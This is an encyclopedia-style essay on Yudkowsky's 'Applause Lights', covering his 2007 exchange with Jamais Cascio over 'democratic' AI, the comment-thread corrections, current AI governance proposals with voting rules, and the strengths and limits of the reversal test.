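# Yudkowsky's "Applause Lights": the call for democratic AI and the reversal test

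## The exchange at the 2007 Singularity Summit and the essay it led to

"Applause Lights" is a short essay on empty phrases in public speech, mostly speech about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and human reasoning, posted it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 11 September 2007. Three days earlier, he had heard a conference speaker call for AI development to be democratic and questioned the speaker from the audience. An applause light is a phrase that prompts an audience to approve but conveys little or no new information. Yudkowsky named it after the lit sign that cues a studio audience to clap.

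The conference was the second Singularity Summit, held on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. "The Singularity" loosely means the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the unpredictable future after it. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky had cofounded, organised the event. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, written for the magazine Reason, that the institute's chief goal was to make sure any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. The institute's director, Emerson (2007), promised 17 speakers for a $50 ticket in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. The speakers included Yudkowsky and Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had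 cofounded the organisation World Changing. Bailey put the audience at about 600, while Omohundro (2007), who also spoke at the summit, put it at about 1,000 in *The Singularity Summit 2007*.

### How the essay was published and what it argues

Overcoming Bias was the blog of the economist Robin Hanson. Econlib (2007) summed up Hanson's case for its theme: people who disagree with you are usually more right than you think, so before you join any cause you should work on your own chances of being wrong. Yudkowsky was posting there almost daily. The list of posts that accompanies his *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (2007) shows new essays on 12, 13 and 14 September, after "Applause Lights". He therefore wrote "Applause Lights" quickly, which matters for the dispute over its accuracy.

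According to Gasarch's *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory*, Yudkowsky and Hanson founded the forum Less Wrong in 2009, and the old posts moved there. Readers of the forum have since given "Applause Lights" 389 points, compared with 205 for "Planning Fallacy", posted six days later, and fewer for the posts in between. Yudkowsky's posts from these years, known as the Sequences, later became the e-book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. Its first part, *Map and Territory*, is an edited and expanded version of some of them. *Book I Map And Territory* lists "Applause Lights" as the ninth and last essay under the heading "Fake Beliefs", after "Professing and Cheering" and "Belief as Attire". The heading fits the essay's claim that an applause light is hardly an assertion. Yudkowsky changed little for the book. The blog post said that the word "democracy", used this way, is not so much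 "a propositional statement or belief" as a cue to clap, and the book version of *Applause Lights* omits "or belief".

Yudkowsky's argument, which takes fewer than a thousand words, starts from the exchange at the Summit, where the speaker could not tell him how the parties to a "democratic" AI project would settle their disagreements. He argues that the substance of a democracy is the specific mechanism that resolves policy conflicts, since people who all wanted the same policies would not need a democracy. His first tool is therefore the mechanism question: by what procedure would groups that disagree settle their conflict? In his view, someone who calls for democracy with no answer in mind has only told the audience when to cheer. He thinks most applause lights are more blatant and can be detected with a second tool, the reversal test: if nobody would say the opposite of a sentence, the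 sentence probably conveys no new information. His example is "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI." He grants that such a sentence can have honest uses, such as opening a discussion, but he considers it an applause light if no specifics follow. The essay ends with a mock talk on AI made only of applause lights.

### The exchange in Yudkowsky's telling

Yudkowsky's *Applause Lights* (2007) opens with an unnamed speaker who "called for democratic, multinational development of artificial intelligence". Yudkowsky gives neither the title of the talk nor any of its argument. The essay then moves to his own turn at the microphone, where the conversation consists of three questions and three replies.

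Yudkowsky first asked the speaker to compare two cases. In one, a group of democratic republics forms a consortium to build AI, and heavy politicking gives some interest groups unusual influence while others lose out. In the other, rebel nerds build an AI in a basement and instruct it to poll everyone in the world, handing out cellphones to people who have none, and to do whatever the majority wants. He asked which was more "democratic" and whether the speaker would feel safe with either. Yudkowsky explains that he wanted to learn whether the speaker trusted democratic politics to work well enough in practice or thought voting morally right in itself.

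The speaker dismissed both cases, saying that the first sounded like an editorial in Reason magazine and the second like the plot of a Hollywood film. Yudkowsky, who says he was confused, then asked what kind of democratic process the speaker did have in mind. The speaker replied that he meant something like the Human Genome Project, the internationally sponsored effort to sequence all of human DNA. Yudkowsky's last question, which is central to the essay, was how different interest groups would resolve their conflicts in a structure like that. The speaker answered, "I don't know."

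Yudkowsky's account of the exchange is very tidy. The speaker uses an appealing word, jokes when asked what it means, cites a famous project when the joke fails, and admits at the third question that he has no answer. Yudkowsky takes some of the blame, writing that he "mistook the applause light for a policy suggestion, with subsequent embarrassment for all". But in writing this, Yudkowsky still assumes the main point against the speaker, that the speaker had made no policy suggestion.

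The essay also quotes "some dictator or other" who believed his country was already within a democratic system, although a few factors were missing, "like the expression of the people's will". Commenters soon traced the quotation to a 1981 Time interview with Roberto Viola, then president of Argentina. Yudkowsky had forgotten who said it, but his shortened version was nearly right. He remembered the Summit less accurately, though it had taken place only three days before he wrote the essay.

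### What Cascio had said from the podium

The speaker was Cascio, who already had an established interest in the politics of technology. He had studied history, anthropology and political science. In the interview accompanying Singularity Weblog's *Jamais Cascio on Singularity 1 on 1*, he complained that people who create new technology rarely consider its ethical and political implications. Cascio (2004) had also objected in *Open the Future* to the fatalism of Singularity enthusiasts, some of whom held that the universe was built to produce a Singularity and that resistance was ridiculous.

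The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published the text of Cascio's 2007 talk. Most of it is about everyday technology. Cascio and two colleagues had drawn up four scenarios for the next decade of networked media: immersive virtual worlds, digital models of the real world such as Google Earth, information laid over what a person sees, and devices that record a person's whole life. In the talk, he suggested that each could also be a path to the Singularity, because each would work better with more intelligent software.

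Cascio based his political argument on this point. Because people make software, it carries their choices and biases, often without their noticing, and the first self-aware systems will too. He did not think this was bad in itself, since it gives people some influence over how the systems turn out, but he worried that outsiders might be unable to see the bias. If the makers of such a system promise that they have our best interests in mind, how do we know that they mean the same thing by that as we do? He concluded that "We need an Open Singularity," because trust depends on transparency and transparency depends on openness.

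Cascio asked for two things under that name. The lesser request was that the discussion include, from early on, people outside a self-selected group of technologists and philosophers, because democracy could not be added at the end. He preferred to go much further and "open source" the Singularity, letting millions of collaborators examine the software and models, look for flaws and help write the code. He admitted that this carried risks from accidents and from people who wish others harm, but he thought secrecy was worse. He cited digital security and the global response to SARS as cases where open information had made a danger easier to manage.

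In the passage most relevant to the essay, Cascio then told the audience that democracy is a messy process in which participation matters more than efficiency. "We may not have an answer now as to how to do this," he said, adding that he suspected they did not. He therefore called on people who embraced the Singularity to work at least as hard on the global inclusion of interests as on bringing the Singularity about.

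If Cascio kept to his text, he had already admitted in the talk much of what he concedes in the "I don't know" that ends Yudkowsky's version, and had called the gap a job for the audience. Yudkowsky leaves this out, which makes the final answer read more like a surprise confession. The earlier admission would also confirm Yudkowsky's diagnosis on one narrow point, since it shows Cascio knew he was calling for democracy without a procedure for settling conflicts.

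The essay's other charge, that Cascio made no policy suggestion, looks weaker beside the printed text. Open-sourcing advanced AI is a specific proposal that many people would oppose. According to Bailey, another speaker, J. Storrs Hall, also recommended open source for AIs because people trust what they can inspect. Neither of Yudkowsky's two cases resembles this proposal. One has governments bargaining in a consortium, and the other has a secret project in a basement, which is close to what Cascio was warning against, so it is not so odd that Cascio declined to choose. Still, open source determines only who may inspect the code and work on it. If two groups of contributors want the finished system to do incompatible things, publishing the code does not decide between them, and the question of what mechanism would do so remains.

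### The comments of 10 October 2007

A month after the essay appeared, Cascio replied in the comments. He identified himself as the speaker, added parts of his answers that Yudkowsky had left out, and said he had expected a semi-hostile audience.

That last remark matters more than it may seem to, because the essay explains the word "democratic" by saying that the audience was supposed to cheer, and a speaker who expects a cool reception is less likely to be seeking cheers. The printed talk supports Cascio. He was the guest of an institute devoted to friendly AI, and he told its audience that all the talk of "friendly AI" would be meaningless if only the few hundred people in the room got to decide what it meant. A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that a phrase may work as an applause light whatever the speaker intends, and that "democratic" is a safe word because even a hostile listener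 hesitates to oppose it. That is a fair point about the word, but it isn't a persuasive account of what Cascio was trying to do that day.

Yudkowsky replied in the same thread. He conceded that the audio differed from his memory, and in particular that Cascio had offered the Human Genome Project as an example unprompted. In the essay, the speaker gives that example only after Yudkowsky asks, "Then what kind of democratic process did you have in mind?", which makes him seem reluctant to propose a model. Yudkowsky also explained that he left Cascio unnamed, as he does with other people, to avoid caricaturing him. The motive is decent, but a reader who doesn't know who spoke cannot look up the talk and find the open-source proposal or the admission about democracy.

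IEET's note of 25 September, *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007), linked to an MP3 of Cascio's talk and to an interview that the Singularity Institute had filmed with him the night before the Summit. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists a recording and a transcript of the talk under the title "Metaverse Singularity". No independent record of the audience questions at his talk has turned up. Orban's *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) covers the morning of 8 September, including Yudkowsky's talk and some audience questions, but Cascio did not speak that morning. Bailey's report appeared in the magazine that Cascio had joked about, on the same day as the essay, and does not mention Cascio. The wording of the exchange therefore rests on the accounts of the two participants, one of whom corrected his after going back to the audio.

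Judging by the talk and the thread, the essay described Cascio unfairly. It shortened his answers, put at least one of them in the wrong place, and left out his proposal. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a sentence is probably an applause light if no specifics follow it, but Cascio did go on to give some specifics.

The general argument does not depend on Cascio. Even if Yudkowsky had invented the speaker, it would be reasonable to ask anyone who calls for democratic AI how disagreements would be settled, and Cascio grants in his own text that this question was open in 2007. But the corrections remove the essay's only worked example of someone whose call for "democratic" AI had no substance, so the claim that such calls are usually empty needs better support than this anecdote.

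## What a call for democratic AI has to specify

Cascio turned out to be a poor example of an empty call for democratic AI, but anyone who calls for democratic AI still has to say what mechanism would make it democratic. The mechanism matters because people want democracy for different reasons, and those reasons can favour very different AI projects.

### Two reasons for wanting democracy

Some people trust democratic politics in practice because they expect elected governments that bargain and compromise to do better than the alternatives. Others think voting is morally right in itself, so everyone a decision affects should have an equal say even if the result is worse. Both groups support holding an ordinary election, so nobody needs to ask which reason a speaker has in mind.

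Yudkowsky's two scenarios separate these reasons. Elected governments run the consortium of republics, so it has democratic institutions, but it lacks equality because some interest groups get far more than their share. The basement AI treats people equally by polling everyone on Earth and obeying the majority, but nobody elected or authorised the people who built it. Someone who trusts working democratic politics should lean towards the consortium, while someone who believes in voting as such should lean towards the basement AI. Whether either project would be safe is a separate question, since a person could think a global poll fair and still dread what the majority would order.

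A person can reasonably reject both cases. One commenter objected that doing whatever the majority wants is not democracy, and many democrats would agree, since democratic constitutions usually protect minorities. Cascio later said he had added that the consortium's messy process had critical benefits and the basement AI important drawbacks. But a person who rejects both cases has to begin describing a procedure in order to say what a better arrangement would contain, perhaps a consortium with equal votes or a poll that cannot override basic rights.

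### The argument and its critics

Yudkowsky's argument has three steps:

1. Democracy matters only where groups disagree.
2. What settles a disagreement is a procedure. It could be a direct majority vote, an elected legislature or even an AI that responds to voters, but it has to be something.
3. So a person who calls for democracy with no procedure in mind proposes nothing.

If the word "democratic" doesn't require a procedure, even a military government can be called democratic. The Argentine president Roberto Viola, whose remark Yudkowsky half remembered, was a former army commander who led such a government. He told TIME that Argentina was already democratic because freedom and justice, which he considered the fundamental values of democracy, were in force. His definition consisted only of values and included no way for Argentines to vote him out.

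In the comments, Yudkowsky said he had been thinking of George Orwell's *Politics and the English Language* (1946) as he wrote, and he quoted its passage on democracy. Orwell observes that the word has no agreed definition and that people on all sides resist giving it one. Calling a country democratic praises it, so the defenders of every regime claim the word and fear losing it if its meaning is fixed. They have a private definition and let the audience assume a different one.

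This explanation fits Viola much better than Cascio, who didn't conceal a definition and admitted that he had no answer. Orwell has another explanation that is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of an applause light. He says that people who build their sentences from ready-made phrases save effort but can hide their meaning even from themselves.

Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had gone too far. Leonard and Azgerod replied that "democratic" excludes oligarchy even if the speaker leaves the procedure open. Leonard argued that many people use "democracy" to mean a general kind of mechanism that gives every member some formal representation, and that the details matter less. Viola's interview shows that speakers do not always respect this limit, but most listeners do. For them the word rules out a great deal, including a single company deciding alone.

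Details such as the voting rule can still decide the outcome. Suppose nine countries run an AI project, and the largest wants to release a model that the other eight want to hold back. With one vote per country, the release fails eight to one. If votes are proportional to money invested and the largest country has paid for more than half, the release goes ahead. Every member has formal representation under both rules, so a call for a "democratic" project does not settle which rule to adopt.

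Another commenter, Balan, suggested that the speaker probably meant that people with little political power should not be ignored, which is a real demand because such people are ignored all the time. Critics called this circular, since having little power just means being ignored. The objection fails on the natural reading, as one of the critics later conceded, because Balan is saying that particular people who lack power now should gain some. A better reply came from a commenter who asked for Balan's views on whether Solna, a municipality in Sweden, should spend more on the stairs above its station or on a traffic light, since the decision would not be fully democratic without Balan's input. Nobody can have a say in everything, so a plea for inclusion needs a rule about who gets a say in what, and Balan's version has none.

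Jiro, a later commenter, thought Yudkowsky was uncharitable about the Human Genome Project. Jiro argued that a person can know that something works without knowing how, so "do it the way they did" may be a sensible proposal. This is right in general, but only if the project being copied solved the problem in question. Another commenter cited *The Genome War*, a book on the race between the public project and a private company, as evidence that the groups involved never resolved their conflicts. Even if that is too harsh, the scientists on the public project largely wanted the same thing, a complete sequence, so their example is a weak guide to what happens when the members of a project want an AI to do incompatible things.

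The argument fails at its conclusion, because a person who calls for democracy with no procedure in mind has still proposed a limit on which procedures are acceptable, and sometimes a goal such as Balan's. But they have not proposed a plan that anyone could carry out. The opening claim is also a little too strong, because people who agree on a policy may still want a way to remove officials who carry it out badly. That does not help the speaker much, since removing officials also takes a procedure.

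### Agreement in the abstract

One commenter observed that "equality", like "democracy", has everyone's support until somebody gets specific, and then support falls. Political scientists had measured this effect for democracy decades earlier. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) examined the common claim that a democracy needs near-unanimous agreement on its basic principles. They randomly sampled one per cent of the registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor in Michigan and Tallahassee in Florida.

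Interviewers asked these voters whether they agreed with five abstract statements, such as "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy," and ten specific ones. Prothro and Grigg had deduced the "democratic" answer to each specific statement from the abstract ones. For example, if every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, then people who pay no taxes should be able to vote in a city referendum on tax-funded projects.

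Between 94.7% and 98.0% of the voters accepted the abstract principles, but agreement never reached 90% on any of the ten specific statements. On six, voters in both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity. Those six included whether to limit a referendum to well-informed people and whether to let someone give a speech against churches and religion. Majorities chose the undemocratic answer on four of the ten statements in Ann Arbor and on six in Tallahassee. Highly educated voters gave the most democratic answers throughout, but even among them, 75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee wanted only taxpayers to vote on tax-funded projects.

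Prothro and Grigg had chosen samples likely to agree, since theorists most expected consensus among educated people and registered voters. But they also picked hard cases. Three of the six most divisive statements were about Communists, and the researchers assumed that many respondents were reacting to Communism more than to free speech. What people tell an interviewer also differs from what they do. In Tallahassee, 42.0% said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, yet white residents had made no effort to obstruct a Black candidate who had campaigned there a few months earlier.

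The survey supports Yudkowsky's practical warning. If nearly everyone approves of democracy in the abstract, a speaker who wins applause for it learns very little about which arrangements the audience would accept. But the abstract principles still have content, since Prothro and Grigg could deduce ten specific answers from them. Many people who endorsed the principles had either not worked out these consequences or did not like them.

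### What people now mean by "democratising AI"

Part of the trouble in 2007 was that Cascio was talking mainly about access to AI and Yudkowsky about control over it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found AI companies using the phrase in four ways:

- Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use.
- Democratising development means helping more people to design and build it.
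- Democratising profits means spreading the money it earns.
- Democratising governance means bringing democratic processes into decisions about how people use, develop, share and regulate AI.

The mechanism question is hardest to answer for the last of these. When the company Stability AI let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion, it needed no vote, because each user could decide separately how to use it. Calls to share profits can also be precise without a vote. Under the Windfall Clause, one scheme that Seger and colleagues describe, an AI firm would bind itself to donate part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a set share of world economic output, such as 1%.

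The meanings can conflict. An AI tool for discovering drugs would directly benefit fairly few researchers, while other people could use it to find new toxins. If the public preferred to restrict the tool, governing it democratically would make its use and development less democratic. Seger and colleagues conclude that democratisation is not good in itself and that governance has to settle the trade-offs. A speaker who promises to democratise AI in all four senses therefore still has to explain how the public would decide.

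Researchers are also often vague about this. According to *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), 59% of the language processing and machine learning papers with democratisation as an explicit theme did not explain how it would come about, and 75% did not state its goal. The stated goals were mostly wider access and use. One person classified the papers, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off.

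OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses the word in the governance sense. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), puts democratisation first among five principles. He wants everyone to have access to AI, and he wants society to make key decisions about it "via democratic processes and with egalitarian principles" instead of leaving them to AI labs. He names no process and does not mention the experiments in public input that OpenAI had been funding since 2023. Leonard's defence applies here, because Altman does exclude something, and the head of a lab concedes something by saying that labs should not decide alone. But Altman does not say whether releasing OpenAI's next model would count as a key decision, or whose vote could stop it. The technology news site The Decoder, in *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, also found it unclear how this would work while AI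 labs put millions into lobbying through Super PACs, the American committees that raise and spend money on elections.

OpenAI is more specific when it addresses the US government. In a statement carried by MLex, a regulatory news service, the company said that choices about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes. It proposed building on existing state safety laws and making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's main institution for the safety of the most advanced AI. In its less detailed principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI wants "accountable democratic institutions" to decide how governments use AI, rather than regimes that do not answer to their populations.

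Within one country, a call for "democratic processes" can be adequate. In the United States, for example, a speaker can mean the existing elections, legislature and courts. This is a stronger example of Jiro's point than the Human Genome Project. The same reasoning does not apply to the multinational development that Cascio called for, because the countries involved have no common legislature.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) counts Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as initial steps towards democratic AI. In Anthropic's project, about a thousand Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. This gave a mechanism for one narrow decision, although Anthropic chose which decision to put to them. To go further, Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale of "Democracy Levels", with milestones for organisations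 that hand over more of their decisions. A scale is better than the label "democratic" because it lets a company say how much power it has given away.

### Two international plans with voting rules

The research organisation Forethought has published a plan that resembles Yudkowsky's consortium of republics. The plan is for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought did roughly what Jiro recommends and looked for an existing organisation to copy. It chose Intelsat, an international body set up to establish and own a global satellite communications network. In a follow-up, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought turned the model into rules but warned that the specifics are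 almost certainly off.

The plan has nine suggested founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes are allocated according to equity. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% goes to all countries in good standing, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%. Companies may invest but not vote.

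Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision. Forethought acknowledges that the plan lets the United States "call the shots day to day" and would be unjust to most of the world's population. It defends the plan as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

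The rules are explicit enough for a reader to find a gap in them. The draft treaty in the appendix keeps the two-thirds vote but leaves out the founders' agreement. If companies bought all of the remaining 23% of the equity, countries would hold 77%, and the American 52% would be about 67.5% of the voting shares, just over two-thirds. If the two-thirds vote counts only voting shares, the United States could make major decisions alone as well.

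Forethought also considers what happens if a member refuses to accept the result, which Yudkowsky's question doesn't cover. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the full set. Both measures guard against the United States seizing the project once AGI is built.

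Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, now proposes an agreement with the opposite purpose. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want countries to halt work towards AI that far exceeds human abilities until they can develop it safely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out the draft in fifteen articles. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and oversee a technical body.

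The draft specifies how decisions are made. The council acts only by consensus, so a proposed change fails if its members cannot agree. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the limits on AI training immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A deadlock therefore usually leaves the existing limits in place, which suits an agreement meant to stop something.

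None of this is democratic in Leonard's sense. Other countries would join and obey the limits, and the council could invite some of them to its debates, but they could vote only if it admitted them as members. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the structure reflects geopolitical realities and that a small council can respond faster. A plan can evidently answer Yudkowsky's question in full without being democratic.

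The rules are weakest for the dispute that would matter most, an accusation by the United States or China that the other is cheating. A challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, needs consensus on the council, so the accused government could block it. The accuser could still rely on its own satellites and intelligence services, which the agreement forbids the other side to obstruct. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has an article on what happens next. It commits the parties to a dispute resolution process to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions", the steps that countries may take to stop dangerous AI work elsewhere.

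## The reversal test: how it works and where it fails

The mechanism question requires a speaker who has proposed, or seemed to propose, some way of deciding things. Yudkowsky offered the reversal test for more blatant applause lights, and a reader can try it on a printed sentence in a few seconds, without anyone to question.

### The test on its own example

*Applause Lights* applies the test to "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI." The reasoning has four steps:

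1. Reverse the sentence: "We shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of AI."
2. Ask whether the reversal sounds abnormal, meaning like something people hardly ever say. It does.
3. Infer that the original is probably normal, the sort of thing people say as a matter of course.
4. Infer that the original conveys no new information.

A sentence that fails the test is not necessarily an applause light, because Yudkowsky allows several honest uses for a sentence that would be uninformative alone. A chair can open a discussion with it. Someone with a specific proposal for balancing can use it to stress why the proposal matters, and a critic can use it against a plan that considers only one side. He also thinks linking such a sentence to an ordinary assertion can teach something to a "bounded rationalist", a reasoner with limited time who has not worked out everything that follows from what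 they know. For example, a manager may agree that AI has risks to balance and also know that the company tests its models only for usefulness, without having connected the two.

Yudkowsky calls the sentence a probable applause light only "if no specifics follow", so anyone who reverses a line from a speech also has to check whether the paragraphs after it give specifics.

The third step can also fail, because a sentence and its reversal can both be abnormal. "The minister is not a lizard" has an absurd reversal, but journalists would be startled to hear a press officer announce it and would want to know who had suggested otherwise. Yudkowsky's "probably" allows for such cases, which are rare in policy speeches.

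### How much a predictable sentence tells a listener

Predictable sentences carry little information, and information theory measures how little. Learning that an event of probability *p* happened provides −log₂ *p* bits of information, so the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. Suppose 99 of every 100 speakers on AI would say the sentence about balance whatever their plans. Hearing it would then provide about 0.014 bits, while noticing that a speaker left it out would provide about 6.6 bits, more than 450 times as much.

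These figures measure surprise, not evidence about the speaker's plans. If speakers say the sentence whether or not they have a plan, a listener who thought there was a 20% chance that this speaker had one should still think so, whether or not the speaker says it. Leaving it out would be surprising, but perhaps the speaker ran out of time.

The result changes if speakers with a plan are more likely to say the sentence. Suppose 90% of them say it, compared with 30% of speakers without a plan, and the listener again starts at 20%. Of 100 speakers, 20 have a plan and 18 of those say the sentence. The other 80 have no plan, and 24 of them say it. So 18 of the 42 speakers who say it have a plan, and the listener's estimate should rise to about 43%. If the speaker leaves the sentence out, the estimate should fall to about 3%.

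In this second example, nobody says the opposite, and speakers who leave the sentence out talk about something else. The reversal sounds as absurd as before, so the sentence still counts as uninformative under the test, even though hearing it has more than doubled the listener's estimate. The argument has a gap here because the test compares a sentence only with its opposite, while a listener learns by comparing it with everything else the speaker might have done, including staying silent. The percentages are invented, and most conference speakers may well be closer to the first example, but a listener can't tell from the reversal alone which example applies.

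### Which opposite to use

A sentence has more than one opposite. The contradictory of "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI" only denies it, as in "We need not balance the risks and opportunities of AI." A contrary makes a competing claim, such as "We should ignore the risks of AI." Hardly anyone would tell an audience to ignore the risks, so the sentence fails the test with the contrary. It passes with the contradictory, because a person who thinks that existing laws and ordinary competition already handle the risks could easily say that we need not do any balancing.

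Yudkowsky does not mention the choice between a contrary and a plain denial. His reversal, "We shouldn't balance", is a contrary, because it means that people should not balance at all, while a plain denial would mean only that they don't have to. His example therefore looks emptier than it would have with the plain denial.

The same difficulty affects a British version of the test. Simon Hoggart, who wrote sketches of Parliament for The Guardian, coined "the law of the ridiculous reverse", which holds that a statement was not worth making if its opposite is plainly absurd. The earliest dated use found so far is in a column of 8 May 2013, more than five years after Yudkowsky's essay, but Hoggart had been writing the sketches since 1993 and could have used the phrase long before, so it isn't clear who came first. The idea is easy to reinvent. A pamphlet from the London consultancy Stanton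 Marris describes a "platitude test" for mission statements. "We care about our customers" fails it because no one would reasonably claim the opposite.

The blog post *The Law of the Ridiculous Reverse* (2015) gives some of Hoggart's examples. "Reduce the burden of excessive regulation" becomes "tie up business with yet more red tape". A commenter called Boris objected that politicians often make such claims to change the status quo, and that the real alternative is to do nothing. Someone who rejects the promise of "a fairer society that rewards people who work hard" may think that society is fair enough and that hard work already pays. Similarly, an opponent of "make America great again" does not want to make America horrible, and may only deny that it has stopped being great.

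Another participant reluctantly conceded the point and suggested applying the law only to unnecessary adjectives. For example, "effective" is unnecessary in a promise to develop "effective strategies", since nobody would promise ineffective ones. People who applied the law more widely could use it to debunk any slogan for change, including "Black lives matter".

Boris's objection also applies to much of what people say about AI. The reverse of "We should take the risks of AI seriously" is ridiculous, but many people believe that we already take those risks seriously enough, and the speaker is disagreeing with them.

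One remedy is always to use the plain denial. Idiomdrottning's *The Null Hypothesis* recommends this for weighing philosophical positions. It says the opposite of "all" should be "some not", because jumping to "none" skips every case in between. But using only plain denials weakens the test for slogans. Almost any call to action has a plain denial that some contented person would accept, so nearly all of them would pass.

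It seems better to look for an opposite that somebody in the debate holds. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested roughly this for political speeches. For each statement, the listener asks whether anyone is considering doing otherwise, disregards the statement if nobody is, and asks why if somebody is. The commenter added that this might not always be wise, because a politician's stated motives and beliefs can help predict choices the speech doesn't cover.

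### Facts and audiences

True statements of fact can also have absurd reversals. No mathematician would say that there is a largest prime number, since this is provably false. But "There is no largest prime number" is still news to a pupil who hasn't seen the proof, and the reversal may sound reasonable to that pupil. People who know a fact well are poor judges of whether it is informative, because knowing it makes the reversal sound absurd to them.

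A defender can fairly reply that the test was meant for speeches, and that nobody applauds statements about prime numbers. But an applause light both tells its audience nothing new and seeks their approval, and the test can detect only the first. "Paris is the capital of France" tells most adults nothing new, yet it doesn't prompt them to approve of anything. The reader has to judge separately whether a sentence is there to win approval.

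Whether a policy sentence is informative also depends on who is listening. One commenter pointed out that even statements resembling applause lights may inform an audience that knows very little about the subject. The call to balance risks and opportunities is stale at an AI policy conference, but it may alert investors to the risks if they have heard only about profits. The commenter also noted that in casual conversation, the speaker may have worked out the thought only the day before and be reporting what feels like a discovery. The verdict on a sentence therefore depends on the audience, and a speech broadcast to several audiences may deserve a different verdict for each.

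### People who do say the reversal

Michael Vassar, another commenter, denied that the reversal in Yudkowsky's example was abnormal. He was fairly sure that many people and organisations routinely argue against balancing the risks and opportunities of various things. He gave the example of deontological ethics, in which people judge acts by rules instead of results and must not weigh certain things. He also named environmentalists, although he thought they had improved, and radical pacifists such as Gandhi, whom people have often praised for refusing to weigh the risks and opportunities of war. He suspected that anyone who wants to appear extraordinarily virtuous has to display this attitude.

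His examples show that "we shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of X" is a normal thing to say about some X, but not that people said it about AI in 2007. Many apparent refusals to balance also result from balancing. A person who wants to ban a technology has often compared the dangers with the benefits and found the dangers far greater, and could accept Yudkowsky's sentence without changing their mind. Only someone who refuses on principle to make the comparison, as a strict pacifist does with war, asserts the reversal.

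A different commenter tried to defend the reversal for AI itself, as a rhetorical pose, arguing that enthusiasts and detractors both underestimate how hard AI is. If so, the detractors' fears are unfounded, and holding back would lose few opportunities for good. The argument is clever, but it is still a form of balancing, because the commenter estimated how much good delay would prevent and judged it small. The attempt ends up supporting Yudkowsky, since it is hard to argue against balancing without weighing risks and opportunities.

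Sometimes the speaker wants the audience to believe that an opponent holds the absurd reversal. A commenter gave the example "we shouldn't be hugging criminals, we should be locking them up." Nobody proposes hugging criminals, but the speaker implies that the other side more or less does, and supporters applaud because it makes the issue look simple. If an opponent really has an unbalanced plan, the sentence falls under Yudkowsky's exception for criticism. If not, it is worse than empty, because it misleads the audience about the opponent. The reversal test correctly flags the sentence but doesn't detect this misrepresentation.

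The essay's lead example, "AI should be developed democratically", is a much clearer case of a sentence whose reversal some people believe, namely that AI should not be developed democratically. Cascio attributed the hostility he had expected to his argument against the "rebel nerd" heroism he saw in how many people working on advanced AI view themselves. A commenter on the essay asked whether people with little political power weren't precisely the ones "who can most safely be ignored". More recently, MIRI's draft agreement openly reserved the main decisions for two governments.

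So the call for democratic AI passes the reversal test. Yudkowsky seems to have partly noticed this, since he sets the case apart from the blatant ones that the test detects. Only the mechanism question reveals that the call lacked a procedure for settling conflicts. The two tools detect different faults, and a sentence can have either fault without the other. Suppose the chair of an international AI project reads out at a meeting a two-thirds voting rule that every member helped to write. The rule fully answers the mechanism question, but the members learn nothing from hearing it.

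### Obvious sentences as reminders and signs of affiliation

"Mind the step" fails the reversal test, because nobody would put up a sign telling people not to mind the step. Regular visitors already know the step is there, but the sign still prevents falls because people forget about the step.

The commenter DSimon defended the sentences in Yudkowsky's mock speech, including one that urges people not to act in fear and panic, or in blind enthusiasm. DSimon granted that this sentence contains nothing new when taken literally. But because people remain vulnerable to biases they know about, DSimon heard a more useful warning behind it, to be careful not to end up like those who meant to stay calm but panicked, or who knew the value of caution but let enthusiasm carry them away.

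Yudkowsky's list of uses doesn't include reminders, though he did not claim that it was complete. Reminders also don't fit well with his condition that specifics should follow, because a good reminder can stand alone. Unlike the speech, the sign hangs where people trip. A speaker who gives a calm conference audience a general warning against panic doesn't say when anyone is likely to panic, and DSimon had to supply the cautionary examples that would make the warning useful. This defence works best for speakers who say when the reminder applies.

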